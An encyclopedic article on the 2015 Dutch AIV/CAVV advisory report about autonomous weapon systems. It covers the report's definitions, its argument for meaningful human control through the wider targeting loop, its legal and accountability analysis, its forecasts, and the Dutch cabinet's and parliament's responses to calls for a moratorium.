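# The 2015 Dutch advisory report on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

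## Why the Dutch government asked for advice, and what the report meant by an autonomous weapon

In October 2015 the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which advises the Dutch government and parliament, issued a joint report with a second advisory body, the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV). The subject was weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* concluded that such weapons are acceptable only if humans keep meaningful control over their use. The ministers of Foreign Affairs and Defence had requested the advice six months earlier, when governments and campaigners were arguing about whether to halt or ban these weapons but had not yet agreed on how to define them.

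The AIV is an independent council that advises on foreign policy, mainly European cooperation, human rights, development cooperation and security policy. Its *Advisory Council* page lists nine members, who come from universities, public administration and knowledge institutions and are appointed by Royal Decree for renewable four-year terms. The CAVV has a narrower task, which is to answer legal questions about how to interpret international law and where that law needs to develop. It has existed in its present form since 1 January 1998.

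Neither body can bind the government, but a minister who has asked for advice on policy must respond to it. Under article 24 of the Advisory Bodies Framework Act, which the Dutch senate reproduces in *Kaderwet adviescolleges*, the minister has three months to tell both houses of parliament what he thinks of the advice, and must explain any delay. The Dutch government took a little over four months in this case, from the end of October 2015 to 4 March 2016. Dutch courts, including the Supreme Court, also use CAVV reports as an aid when they apply international law.

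### The debate of 2013 to 2015

The debate the ministers faced had started in Geneva in the spring of 2013. On 30 May, Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He used the term for robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns asked states for a moratorium on testing, producing, transferring, acquiring and using them until there was an international framework, and he wanted the UN human rights commissioner to set up a high-level panel as a first step. He thought that the laws of war almost always call for human judgement and that a machine that picks out people to kill violates human dignity. But he did not regard every such weapon as unlawful, and thought a defensive system in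 a conventional war between regular armies might be lawful.

In the same year, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots because they believed that letting machines make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 44 states that first set out their views on the subject in a multilateral forum in 2013, almost two dozen of them in the May debate at the Human Rights Council.

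The Dutch peace movement IKV Pax Christi (later PAX) wrote to the foreign minister, Frans Timmermans, about Heyns's report. Timmermans replied in August, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Dodelijke autonome robotwapens* (2013), that it was too early to take a position on a moratorium. He added that anyone assessing the proposal first had to establish which systems it covered, a point that recurs in every later Dutch document.

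Parliament took up the matter during the defence budget debate of 13 and 14 November 2013. Van Ojik, a member for the green party GroenLinks, raised the subject of "killer robots", and the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, promised a written response to Heyns. That response, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2013), followed on 26 November. Hennis-Plasschaert wrote that her ministry was not working on such weapons and had no plans to. She said she understood the concern about them, and held that existing law applied to them in full. She gave no direct answer on the moratorium, which had prompted the letter, but noted that there were no clear definitions and no overview of the lethal autonomous weapons then under development. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming aangehouden motie begroting Defensie* (2013) records that a week later the lower house rejected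 a motion by Van Ojik on autonomous robot weapons, with six opposition parties in favour.

Hennis-Plasschaert embraced only one of Heyns's recommendations, that states apply weapons reviews strictly and be as open about them as possible. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon or method of warfare, whether international law permits it. (Article 36, a British NGO that became prominent in this debate, is named after the provision.) The Netherlands has had a committee for these reviews since 1978, which it re-established in 2007. Its members, from the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence, advise the defence minister on all non-nuclear weapons. Hennis-Plasschaert offered to share the Dutch experience with other countries.

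The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2014), the transcript of a three-hour committee debate on armed drones held on 23 April 2014, shows how muddled the terms still were. Van Ojik had to ask the liberal member Vuijk more than once to distinguish drones with a human pilot on the ground from drones that attack by themselves. Van Ojik argued that nobody can be responsible for what the second kind does, because a machine cannot be held to account. Vuijk disagreed, saying that somebody had programmed the system, drawn up the target profile, switched it on and given the order. The AIV and CAVV would later have to settle much the same disagreement. De Roon, of the right-wing PVV, said that any discussion of automatic weapons should start with anti-personnel mines, which explode under whoever steps on them. Timmermans told the members that at the coming talks in Geneva the Dutch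 would start from the need for a "man in the loop", but he did not explain the phrase.

Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The convention itself contains only general provisions. Its rules on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, of which there were five by 2015. The parties could in principle add a protocol on autonomous weapons, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block it. The talks began with informal meetings of experts in May 2014 and April 2015, which produced no agreement on the main issues or even on a definition of autonomous weapons.

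After the first of these meetings, the Dutch ministers saw a consensus emerging around "meaningful human control" as a factor in judging whether an autonomous weapon meets ethical norms. Some proponents of a ban had coined the phrase, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington (CNAS, 2015). The ministers conceded that views on its meaning differed widely, so states with quite different aims could all subscribe to it.

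### The request and the committee

The ministers put their questions to the two bodies on 7 April 2015, days before the second expert meeting. Bert Koenders, who had succeeded Timmermans (and who would later chair the AIV himself), signed the Dutch government's *Adviesaanvraag over autonome wapensystemen* (2015) together with Hennis-Plasschaert. Fully autonomous weapons with artificial intelligence did not yet exist, they wrote, but their development was "no longer a fanciful idea". In short form, they asked:

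1. What part can autonomous weapons, and autonomous functions within other weapons, play in military action now and in the future?
2. How might such weapons change the way people answer for the use of force, and would meaningful human control, or some other concept, help here?
3. In July 2013 the CAVV had advised that the same law applies to every weapon, autonomous or not, and that this law was adequate for armed drones. Did the new debate give reason to add to that position or amend it?
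4. What did the two bodies think of Heyns's call for a moratorium?
5. How could the Netherlands best contribute to the international debate?

A joint committee led by Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant general and AIV member, prepared the answer. Four of the other seven members were from the CAVV, including its chair Wouter Werner and Terry Gill, a specialist in the law of military operations. The committee consulted four outside experts: Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at Delft; Leon Kester of TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research; Max Louwerse, who held a chair in cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence at Tilburg; and Miriam Struyk of PAX.

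Struyk's inclusion meant that the committee heard the case for a ban from someone campaigning for one. PAX (2015) sought a preventive ban and welcomed the ministers' request. Two years earlier, Struyk (also spelled Struijk) and Merel Ekelhof had argued in an article against killer robots that the supposed benefits of autonomous weapons were contested or hardly attainable, and in no way outweighed the drawbacks (Struijk and Ekelhof, 2013). Ekelhof attended the committee's meetings as an observer while working on a doctorate.

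While the committee was at work, the campaign gained well-known allies. In an open letter of 28 July 2015, more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs urged governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Diplomats were already discussing that phrase, and the signatories now used it to define what should be banned. The AIV adopted the report on 2 October and the CAVV on 12 October. Koenders sent it to parliament on 30 October with his *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2015). Because the technology and the debate were both changing, the two bodies looked mainly at the next ten years.

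### The rules that any weapon has to meet

The third question, whether existing law is enough, depends mostly on international humanitarian law, which governs how parties may fight during an armed conflict. Three of its rules recur throughout the report.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. An attacker has to tell soldiers from civilians, and soldiers who can still fight from those who have surrendered or lie wounded, and must hold fire if there is serious doubt. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. The legal test is what a reasonable commander, weighing harm against advantage in good faith, would have concluded from the information available at the time.

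Precaution is a duty to take care from the planning stage until the attack is over. Commanders must verify the target, choose the weapon, timing and method that spare civilians as far as possible, and warn the population unless a warning would ruin the attack. They must also call off the attack if it turns out that the harm will be excessive, which is difficult with a weapon that nobody can recall.

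### Which weapons count as autonomous

Following the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN's disarmament research institute, AIV/CAVV began their analysis by focusing on a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting a target and attacking it. Only a weapon that performs these functions itself can count as autonomous. An aircraft that refuels in the air without a pilot's help does not qualify on that basis, because refuelling harms no one. Some automation of critical functions is old. During the Second World War Germany used a torpedo that travelled 400 metres, switched on a set of microphones and then steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller.

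Most writers on the subject sort weapons into three classes by the human's position relative to the "loop", the process of selecting and attacking a target. The two bodies adopted the same classes.

With a human in the loop, a person chooses the target and the weapon carries out the attack. The Tomahawk cruise missile is an example. Operators can redirect its latest version in flight, but they cannot intervene after launching guided munitions of the "fire-and-forget" type. Both types are semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

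With a human on the loop, the weapon selects individual targets itself while a person supervises. The Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that Dutch frigates carry against incoming missiles, works this way, as does the Patriot air defence system. The operator knows what type of object the gun will fire at and can intervene. AIV/CAVV acknowledged that an engagement may be over so quickly that the operator cannot prevent a mistake and can only shut the system down afterwards.

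With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects its own targets and nobody can stop the attack. The committee's example is the Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that hunts radar installations. Its operators specify an area, a period and the characteristics of the target radars. The Harpy then flies a search pattern and attacks a radar that matches those characteristics. The operators know what kind of target it will hit and roughly where, but they don't know which particular radar it will be.

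Only this third class meets the report's definition of an autonomous weapon. Humans decide to deploy such a weapon knowing that they cannot stop an attack after launch, and without human involvement it then selects and attacks targets that match criteria set beforehand. A weapon must meet both conditions, which excludes fire-and-forget missiles, which cannot be recalled but do not choose their targets, and the Goalkeeper, which chooses targets under human supervision. Very few weapons in service in 2015 met both conditions. Apart from the Harpy, AIV/CAVV named sensor-fused munitions and the British Brimstone anti-armour missile as sharing most of the characteristics. They left out South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the demilitarised zone that can fire on people in a fully automatic mode.

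AIV/CAVV considered their definition to be in line with those of Heyns, Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense. The match with Heyns's is loose, because his wording covers any robotic weapon that *can* select and attack without further intervention. That appears to include a Goalkeeper, whether or not someone is supervising it. The Dutch definition also depends heavily on whether an operator can stop the weapon. If the Harpy had a radio link that let an operator abort the attack, it would move to the second class, although it would find and choose radars exactly as before.

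AIV/CAVV placed what they called the fully autonomous weapon beyond all three classes. This weapon would attack targets that no human had programmed into it, following rules it had learned or made for itself. It would also do everything that military staffs now do before an attack, from formulating the objective to choosing the time and place. Humans would then be outside even the wider loop, the planning process in which people decide whether to use a weapon such as the Harpy. AIV/CAVV thought it unlikely that anyone would develop a fully autonomous weapon within the next few decades, and doubted that any state would want one. But they thought the growing complexity of autonomous systems might cause humans to lose some or almost all control without anyone intending it, so they urged states to follow developments in artificial intelligence and robotics closely.

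The committee used "fully autonomous" more strictly than the ministers had (and the same two bodies would use the term differently again in 2021). In their request, the ministers had applied it to weapons that select targets and use potentially lethal force without human intervention, and had said that none existed. By the committee's definitions, a weapon that roughly fit that description was already flying, but it was only autonomous. This difference affected the fourth question, in which the ministers had asked about a moratorium on "fully autonomous" weapons. In the committee's sense of the term, the question was about machines several decades away. Going by the wording of his definition, Heyns had proposed his moratorium for a much larger group of weapons, some of which were already in service.

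## What the report argued about human control, law and responsibility

AIV/CAVV argued that the Harpy is under human control even though nobody can call off its attack once it is in the air. In their view, people exercise that control before the launch by choosing the type of target, the search area and the length of the flight. After that, they argued, the weapon makes no decisions and only applies human-written rules to the signals from its sensors. The rest of their case, on law, responsibility and ethics, depends on this argument.

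### The wider loop

A rifleman decides to use force just before firing, but with an autonomous weapon that decision comes earlier, when a commander chooses to deploy the weapon and somebody activates it. AIV/CAVV concluded that anyone judging whether humans are in control has to look at the whole targeting process (the wider loop), not just the narrow loop in which the weapon selects and attacks a specific target.

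A commander who decides early must also know more, including how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, whether the target criteria leave room for false targets, and in what conditions the weapon's behaviour becomes uncertain. Some uncertainty is tolerable where there are only military targets, but much less where there are civilians.

Heyns had already used the phrase "wider loop" in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, where he wrote that humans would stay in this loop because they would program the goals, activate the weapon and, if necessary, deactivate it. The Dutch version leaves out deactivation because, by the committee's definition, nobody can stop an autonomous weapon's attack once it starts. Humans therefore have to exercise all their control over the attack before it begins.

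The process AIV/CAVV had in mind is NATO's six-phase procedure for choosing and attacking targets. An annexe to their report matches the phases with the legal rules. They drew on Mark Roorda, a researcher in Amsterdam, for their account of the procedure. Roorda (2015) described who decides what in *NATO's Targeting Process*, and thanked Terry Gill of the committee and its observer Merel Ekelhof for their comments. Neither text applies the procedure to a Harpy, but suppose a NATO commander wants to use a Harpy-type weapon against an enemy's air defence radars before sending in aircraft.

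1. Objectives. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, sets the strategic goals and approves broad sets of targets, in this case air defences. The joint force commander derives military goals from them, and the staff turn these into tasks, such as putting the radars along a flight route out of action. The goals have to respect the operation's mandate, the rules on when states may use force at all, and humanitarian law.
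2. Target development. Staff study the enemy's network and work out which radars matter. Distinction is the main rule here. A radar is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Hospitals, embassies and cultural property go on a no-strike list. The staff would also need to find out whether there are civilian radars in the area.
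3. Capabilities. Planners compare the weapon with the alternatives, perhaps a crewed aircraft or electronic jamming. Distinction and precaution both apply. If the weapon could not tell the enemy's radars from civilian ones, they would have to reject it or restrict its use.
4. Decision. The commander picks the weapon and assigns it to a unit. Proportionality and precaution come to the fore, and the staff prepare a detailed estimate of the harm to civilians. The commander can attach limits, such as a smaller search area or a shorter flight.
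5. Planning and execution. The unit goes through the earlier steps again in more detail and with fresh intelligence, still under the rules of proportionality and precaution. It programs the area, the period and the radar characteristics, and launches. Only now, at the end of phase five, does the weapon take over. It flies its search pattern and attacks a radar that matches.
6. Assessment. Humans establish what the weapon hit, whether it harmed civilians and whether the attack complied with the law. Their findings feed into the planning of the next attack.

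AIV/CAVV cautioned that this picture is simplified, because in practice the phases overlap and repeat, and most of the rules matter in several phases.

Roorda thought the decision that needed the closest scrutiny was the one at the "point of no return", after which humans can no longer influence the violence. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect, it is the last moment when redirecting still works. For a platform that searches for tanks and fires on them, it is the launch of the platform, however much later it fires. Whoever makes this decision must consider the situation, the weapon's expected behaviour, what might change before it strikes, the quality of the intelligence, and the legal and military limits. If they are not convinced that the effects will stay within those limits, they must postpone or cancel the attack.

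The difficult part is what might change before the weapon strikes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an NGO, called the Dutch approach overly permissive. They found it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that turn up during an operation, and deeply problematic where civilians are present. Roorda's account of NATO doctrine supports their point about dynamic targeting. When staff find an unexpected target, they normally gather more data on it and get approval before anyone attacks. A Harpy that finds a radar nobody knew about attacks without this step. Its users approved an attack on radars of that type without considering that particular radar.

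AIV/CAVV would have agreed that such a weapon rarely belongs in a populated area, but they relied on commanders to keep it out. Amoroso and Tamburrini objected to leaving the weapon unrestrained once it was there. PAX later criticised the report's idea of the "wider loop" as well.

### What makes control meaningful

A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else, is in the loop but has no real control. Article 36 (2014) used this example in a briefing for diplomats, and AIV/CAVV took it up. To specify what such a person lacks, they adopted three components from Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the think tank CNAS:

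- Humans make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use of force is lawful.
- Developers have designed the weapon and tested it in realistic conditions, and its users have had proper training, so that they deploy it judiciously.

Horowitz and Scharre arrived at these by asking what existing uses of weapons have in common. They considered a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range to be in control, even though the pilot never sees the target and relies entirely on sensors and computers. They rejected a stricter standard that ICRAC had proposed in 2014, requiring a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Their objection, which AIV/CAVV repeated, was that people have used weapons without either since at least the invention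 of the catapult.

If the components describe what armed forces already do, existing practices will tend to meet the standard, including any that deserve criticism. AIV/CAVV acknowledged that the requirements apply to all weapons. Roorda, who agreed with the components, concluded that the concept of meaningful human control added nothing to existing law and good procedure. The committee also changed the third component slightly. For Horowitz and Scharre, the purpose of design, testing and training was "effective control over the use of the weapon". In the Dutch text, the purpose is to deploy the weapon judiciously, which puts the emphasis on the decision to launch.

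The ministers had asked whether another concept might work better than "meaningful human control", and AIV/CAVV considered two. The first was judgment, the term used in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. People exercise judgment when they design, buy and deploy a weapon, and meaningful control requires it. But AIV/CAVV argued that someone can exercise judgment without having control, and that the word suggests supervision. The second was predictability. A commander has to be able to foresee what might happen, though not exactly what will, and this depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon. AIV/CAVV treated predictability as one aspect of control, too narrow to replace it. They also had a diplomatic reason to keep "meaningful human control", since states seemed to be converging on it as the test of which autonomous weapons are acceptable.

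People used the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean different things. Article 36 (2016) claimed to have coined it in a longer form, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The last three words matter because, as Article 36 explained, humanitarian law applies to individual attacks, and commanders have to make their legal judgments about these. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported control over individual attacks at one of the CCW expert meetings. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined the concept as control over the selection and engagement of targets, which is the narrow loop.

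The Dutch position is closer to Article 36's than it looks. The NGO accepted that a commander also exercises control by limiting where and for how long a weapon searches, so it did not insist that a human pick every target. It thought that in a small, fixed area and a short time a commander should be able to predict the effects. How much control is required therefore depends largely on what counts as one attack. When assessing proportionality, AIV/CAVV treated a series of directly related attacks as a single attack. If a commander can describe a day of searching over a whole province as one attack, a requirement to control individual attacks demands very little. Article 36 warned in 2017 that autonomy would encourage ever wider readings of the word "attack". It proposed a new legal obligation to prevent this, which the Dutch bodies thought unnecessary.

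They did borrow from the NGO a list of four things that weaken human control and increase the risk to civilians:

- The weapon operates for longer.
- It covers a wider area.
- Its target criteria are broader.
- There are more people or objects in the area that could match those criteria.

A Harpy-type weapon does well on all four when it makes a short flight over open sea, but not when it circles near a busy civilian airport. AIV/CAVV gave the example of a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape and might attack a school bus in a populated area. They also considered a gun fixed to a ship easier to control than a weapon that travels.

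Experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces are aware of the problem. Article 36, drawing on the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reported that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a human to monitor each attack until impact, because the missile's ability to find its own targets did not suit that war. Either side can cite this case as support. The people in the wider loop recognised the danger and acted on it, as AIV/CAVV would expect, but they did so by putting a human back into the narrow loop.

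### What the law allows

Humanitarian law bans a weapon outright if its users cannot direct it at military targets alone, as with bacteriological weapons; if it causes unnecessary suffering, as exploding bullets do; or if its users cannot contain its effects. AIV/CAVV's example of uncontained effects was a computer virus that disables the emergency services along with the enemy's communications. Autonomous weapons have in common only that they perform the critical functions themselves, so the committee saw no reason for all of them to fall under one of these bans. States have to judge each weapon separately, through a weapons review. The committee also found no rule that people may only kill face to face, and it pointed out that soldiers have fought from a distance since the ballista.

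However, AIV/CAVV thought the weapons could not apply the law themselves. It expected that no weapon in the foreseeable future could tell a civilian who takes part in the fighting from one who fires into the air at a wedding, or recognise in general that a soldier is wounded or has surrendered. Proportionality and precaution are harder still, because both require a partly subjective estimate of military advantage in circumstances that can change quickly.

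Opponents of autonomous weapons used similar observations to argue for a ban. AIV/CAVV did not call for one, because in their view the law binds the people who use a weapon. Roorda likewise argued that the rules concern the result, whether it comes from the weapon's own abilities or from the way people use it. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians may therefore be lawful where there are none.

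AIV/CAVV would allow deployment only where it is almost certain that nobody will violate humanitarian law. They said this will generally be the case on the high seas, in the air, under water and in sparsely populated areas. They expected the number of suitable situations to be limited, because many modern wars take place among civilians, against fighters who deliberately look like them.

Human rights law governs the use of force outside the conduct of hostilities, for instance when police maintain public order. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, it permits lethal force only as a last resort to protect human life. AIV/CAVV concluded that killing with an autonomous weapon in such a setting will almost always be unlawful. Police usually have alternatives, such as arrest, and when they cannot avoid lethal force, it should always remain under human control. The committee did not object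 to autonomous systems that watch over remote areas or power stations.

In answer to the ministers' third question, AIV/CAVV upheld the CAVV's 2013 view that existing law was enough. Horowitz and Scharre had described two schools of thought without choosing between them. One treated meaningful human control as a means of complying with the law, and the other treated it as an additional legal principle. AIV/CAVV chose the first, regarding the concept as a standard that follows from existing law and practice. They wanted states to use it as a benchmark in weapons reviews.

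### Who is responsible

Human Rights Watch and ICRAC favoured a ban partly because of what they called an accountability gap. They argued that if a weapon selects the wrong target, there may be no individual to hold responsible. AIV/CAVV replied that responsibility remains but shifts from the soldier who would have chosen the target to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon and, potentially, to the person who activates it.

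Someone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had used any other weapon. But command responsibility, which holds superiors responsible for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, is of little use when the weapon itself makes an error, because, as AIV/CAVV noted, a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot be punished.

The difficult case is a commander who does not want a war crime to happen but risks one. Dutch criminal law treats this as recklessness if the commander knowingly accepts a substantial risk. AIV/CAVV gave the examples of deploying a weapon in a type of situation it was not developed for and leaving it to poorly trained operators.

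Such a commander may not be liable under international criminal law. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. Unless the statute provides otherwise, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that it might follow may not be enough. AIV/CAVV reported that most scholars think the article excludes recklessness and that the court's case law tends the same way. They conceded that this reading would leave an accountability gap, but replied that the court could still interpret the article differently and that every national legal system punishes some form of recklessness.

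The report's summary nevertheless says that there is no accountability gap as long as humans decide on deployment. This is true at most of national law. The gap at the International Criminal Court is serious because the court exists for cases that national courts are unwilling or unable to prosecute. A reckless commander whose own state does not prosecute could therefore escape conviction there too.

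AIV/CAVV's general argument is also weak where it infers that accountability exists whenever a deployment violates humanitarian law. A violation may make only the state responsible, since convicting a person also requires proof of what that person knew or intended. The committee did say that states had to use reliable suppliers, test weapons adequately and ensure that commanders understood them. It cited a ruling that held Eritrea responsible for bombing Mekele airport with "utterly inexperienced" pilots. It also admitted that individual victims would often find it hard to take a foreign state to court.

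Autonomous weapons may also cause accidents that nobody foresaw. Horowitz and Scharre cited the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing the crews, as a real example of a system striking the wrong target without a human having chosen it. AIV/CAVV considered such a malfunction not fundamentally different from the failure of any other weapon, although they accepted that the risk grows with complexity. They expected the threat of prosecution to make commanders cautious. Roorda saw a paradox in this, because commanders may understand a more sophisticated weapon less and therefore may restrict it more tightly.

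### The forecasts

Much of this holds only while humans remain in the wider loop, so AIV/CAVV had to estimate how long that would last. They made their forecasts in October 2015, so the ten-year ones ran until October 2025.

| What AIV/CAVV expected | Their wording on time |
|---|---|
| Weapons will not weigh military advantage against civilian harm by themselves | "highly unlikely" to do so "within the next 10 years, at least not in most situations" |
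| Weapons will not make the assessments for precaution by themselves | "within the next 10 years", in "the vast majority of cases" |
| Humans will remain responsible for applying distinction, proportionality and precaution | "for at least the next 10 years" |
| Autonomous weapons will remain under meaningful human control | "for the next ten years at least" |
| Swarms of small, cheap autonomous systems will become operational | "within the next decade" |
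| New autonomous weapons will still require human decisions in the wider loop | "the next 10 years and, in all likelihood, the next few decades" |
| Humans will remain responsible for deciding whether to deploy weapons | "for at least the next few decades" |
| Nobody will develop fully autonomous weapons, in the 2015 sense | "unlikely" to happen "within the next few decades" |
| No weapon will be able to apply the legal limits on lethal force in policing | "highly unlikely" to be able to "within the next few decades" |
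| Self-learning systems will not undermine human control by changing their own rules | "will not happen within the next few decades" |

The report's time frames were not entirely consistent. It said in one place that humans would stay in the wider loop "for at least the next decade", and in another that they would keep the decision to deploy for a few decades. On distinction, it referred to ten years in one passage and only to "the foreseeable future" in another. It said that humans might lose control in the longer term if weapons learned to rewrite their own rules or computers took over command. It also said that meaningful control ceases to exist once people can no longer predict what a weapon will do.

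### Human dignity

In 2013 Heyns had asked whether it might be wrong in itself to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and killed fewer people than soldiers do. If so, no benefit could justify it. AIV/CAVV contrasted this with the view of Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, who expected engineers could eventually build weapons that behave more ethically than humans, because machines don't feel anger or a need to defend themselves. Human Rights Watch replied that machines also lack compassion.

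AIV/CAVV did not try to settle this dispute. It held that dignity and other ethical issues pose no serious problem as long as humans keep meaningful control, because in the wider loop a person has weighed the decision and intends to use lethal force. It also held that the weapons should not be used without such control. It added that society would probably face the underlying questions first with driverless cars, which will also have to act when every option leads to deaths.

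Heyns partly agreed with the report. By April 2015 he was telling the experts in Geneva that autonomous weapons could and should have a place in armed conflict as long as they remained tools under meaningful human control. One argument holds that whoever programs a weapon for a defined area and a limited time has already assessed necessity and proportionality, and he thought this was a potentially useful way to interpret such control. But he maintained that the law assumes a human decides on each lawful attack, and that dignity is at stake once humans no longer take part in life-and-death decisions.

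Whether human control in the wider loop is enough depends on what a human has to decide. If someone only has to choose to use lethal force in a certain place against a certain kind of target, a Harpy meets the requirement. If someone has to consider the particular person who will die, no weapon that selects its own human targets can meet it, however careful the planning. AIV/CAVV took the first view without arguing against the second. Their main example did not require them to, because it was a weapon that looks for radars, not people.

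## The recommendations, the cabinet's response and the objections, 2015 to 2016

AIV/CAVV closed their report with eleven recommendations. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) replied for the cabinet on 4 March 2016 in *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* and agreed with all of them, at least in outline. They also adopted the advisers' definition of an autonomous weapon and their view that meaningful human control needed no new law. Much of their reply described what the government was already doing.

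| No. | What AIV/CAVV advised | What the cabinet answered | New or existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give autonomous weapons a role in the Dutch armed forces, always under meaningful human control | Agreed, and warned that opponents might use such weapons against Dutch troops | Agreement in principle |
| 2 | Distinguish autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones (2015 sense) | Agreed, and rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance | Agreement in principle |
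| 3 | Stay active in the CCW and in touch with NGOs and scientists | Pointed to research it was funding, including work by the UN's disarmament institute | Under way |
| 4 | Seek quick agreement in the CCW on definitions, with "loop" meaning the whole targeting process, and coordinate within NATO | Agreed on definitions; had already called for a formal group of experts | Under way |
| 5 | Press other states to carry out weapons reviews and be more open about them | Had done so in 2014 and 2015 and would continue | Under way |
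| 6 | Apply weapons reviews strictly when buying autonomous weapons, with meaningful human control as a benchmark | Promised to state explicitly, when buying weapons with autonomous functions, that a review had taken place | New commitment |
| 7 | Ensure "morally responsible engineering" at the design stage | Saw this as confirming its policy | Existing policy |
| 8 | Test autonomous weapons extensively in realistic conditions | Already did so | Existing policy |
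| 9 | Cover autonomous weapons in ethics training, especially for commanders | Already taught soldiers about the ethics of using weapons | Existing practice |
| 10 | Work towards an international guide to how existing law applies | Promised to propose one at the CCW meeting in April 2016 | New commitment |
| 11 | Review the advice after five years | Promised to do so | New commitment |

The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), which contains written questions from five parties and the ministers' replies of 30 May, sets out a modest promise about weapons reviews. The letters in which the Ministry of Defence tells parliament what it needs to buy would include a statement that the ministry's committee had reviewed the weapon. Parliament receives these letters for strategic projects above €25 million and for politically sensitive ones. The ministers did not promise to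 disclose the committee's reasoning or any conditions it had attached. GroenLinks had asked for a debate on the principle before any purchase, and the ministers offered this statement instead.

AIV/CAVV used "morally responsible engineering" to mean that designers should consider from the start who will be accountable for a weapon's use. The ministers took this to mean that the design must give people the information they need for control, clearly and in time.

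### The case against a moratorium

AIV/CAVV opposed Heyns's moratorium for the time being because they considered it both unnecessary and impracticable.

They thought it unnecessary because they expected that, for at least ten years, people would keep control of autonomous weapons and apply the law when using them. They also wanted research to continue. Max Louwerse, one of the experts they consulted, believed that nobody could keep track of the ethical and legal issues without thoroughly understanding the systems.

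A moratorium would be difficult in practice because much of the relevant software comes from civilian industry and becomes part of a weapon only when somebody combines it with particular hardware. It is therefore hard to say, while the software is still in development, what should be forbidden. AIV/CAVV also asked "a moratorium on what?" because states had not agreed on definitions.

AIV/CAVV expected verification to be harder than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, but anyone can obtain a programming language. The Non-Proliferation Treaty distinguishes states that have nuclear weapons from those that do not, and they saw no way to make such a distinction for a technology that civilian companies also use. Inspectors would also need access to those companies, which they doubted many governments would accept. They also thought that states would not trust one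 another to comply.

Finally, hardly any government wanted a moratorium. As far as the committee knew, only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan had supported a moratorium or a ban at the CCW meeting of April 2015. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, thought states would not ban autonomous weapons until they better understood what the weapons could do and what harm they might cause.

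Dual use and verification are serious obstacles to a ban on developing autonomous weapons. These problems matter less for a ban on use, which would not restrict civilian research, and Heyns had proposed suspending both development and use. GroenLinks later asked whether the dual-use problem did not apply equally to chemical weapons, which states had banned. The ministers replied that chemical weapons require equipment and substances from a few industries, whereas autonomy consists largely of software and is spreading through cars, aviation, health care and finance. This difference explains why export controls would be difficult, but not why states could not prohibit use.

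The lack of an agreed definition is also a reason to negotiate one, and the committee had written its own. PAX pointed out in November 2015 that states had made treaties on cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers even though humanitarian law already limited how armed forces could use them. The small number of supporters was a stronger objection, because a treaty that few states join achieves little. But support could grow, and AIV/CAVV accepted that advances in artificial intelligence and robotics might make them revise their position.

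### The Grashoff motion and the cabinet's position

The lower house voted on a moratorium before the cabinet had replied to the report. On 19 November, GroenLinks member Grashoff (2015) proposed in *Motie van het lid Grashoff* that the government follow Heyns and impose a moratorium on the development, transfer, introduction and use of "fully autonomous robot weapons". Grashoff argued that these weapons could select and kill people without human intervention and that they threatened the right to life.

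Koenders replied the same evening, at the end of a debate on the foreign affairs budget. According to the Tweede Kamer (2015) transcript, he said that he had sent members the AIV/CAVV report and did not know whether anyone had taken note of it. He shared the concerns but advised against the motion, saying that work on robots could also bring social and humanitarian benefits and that the Red Cross considered a moratorium unfeasible.

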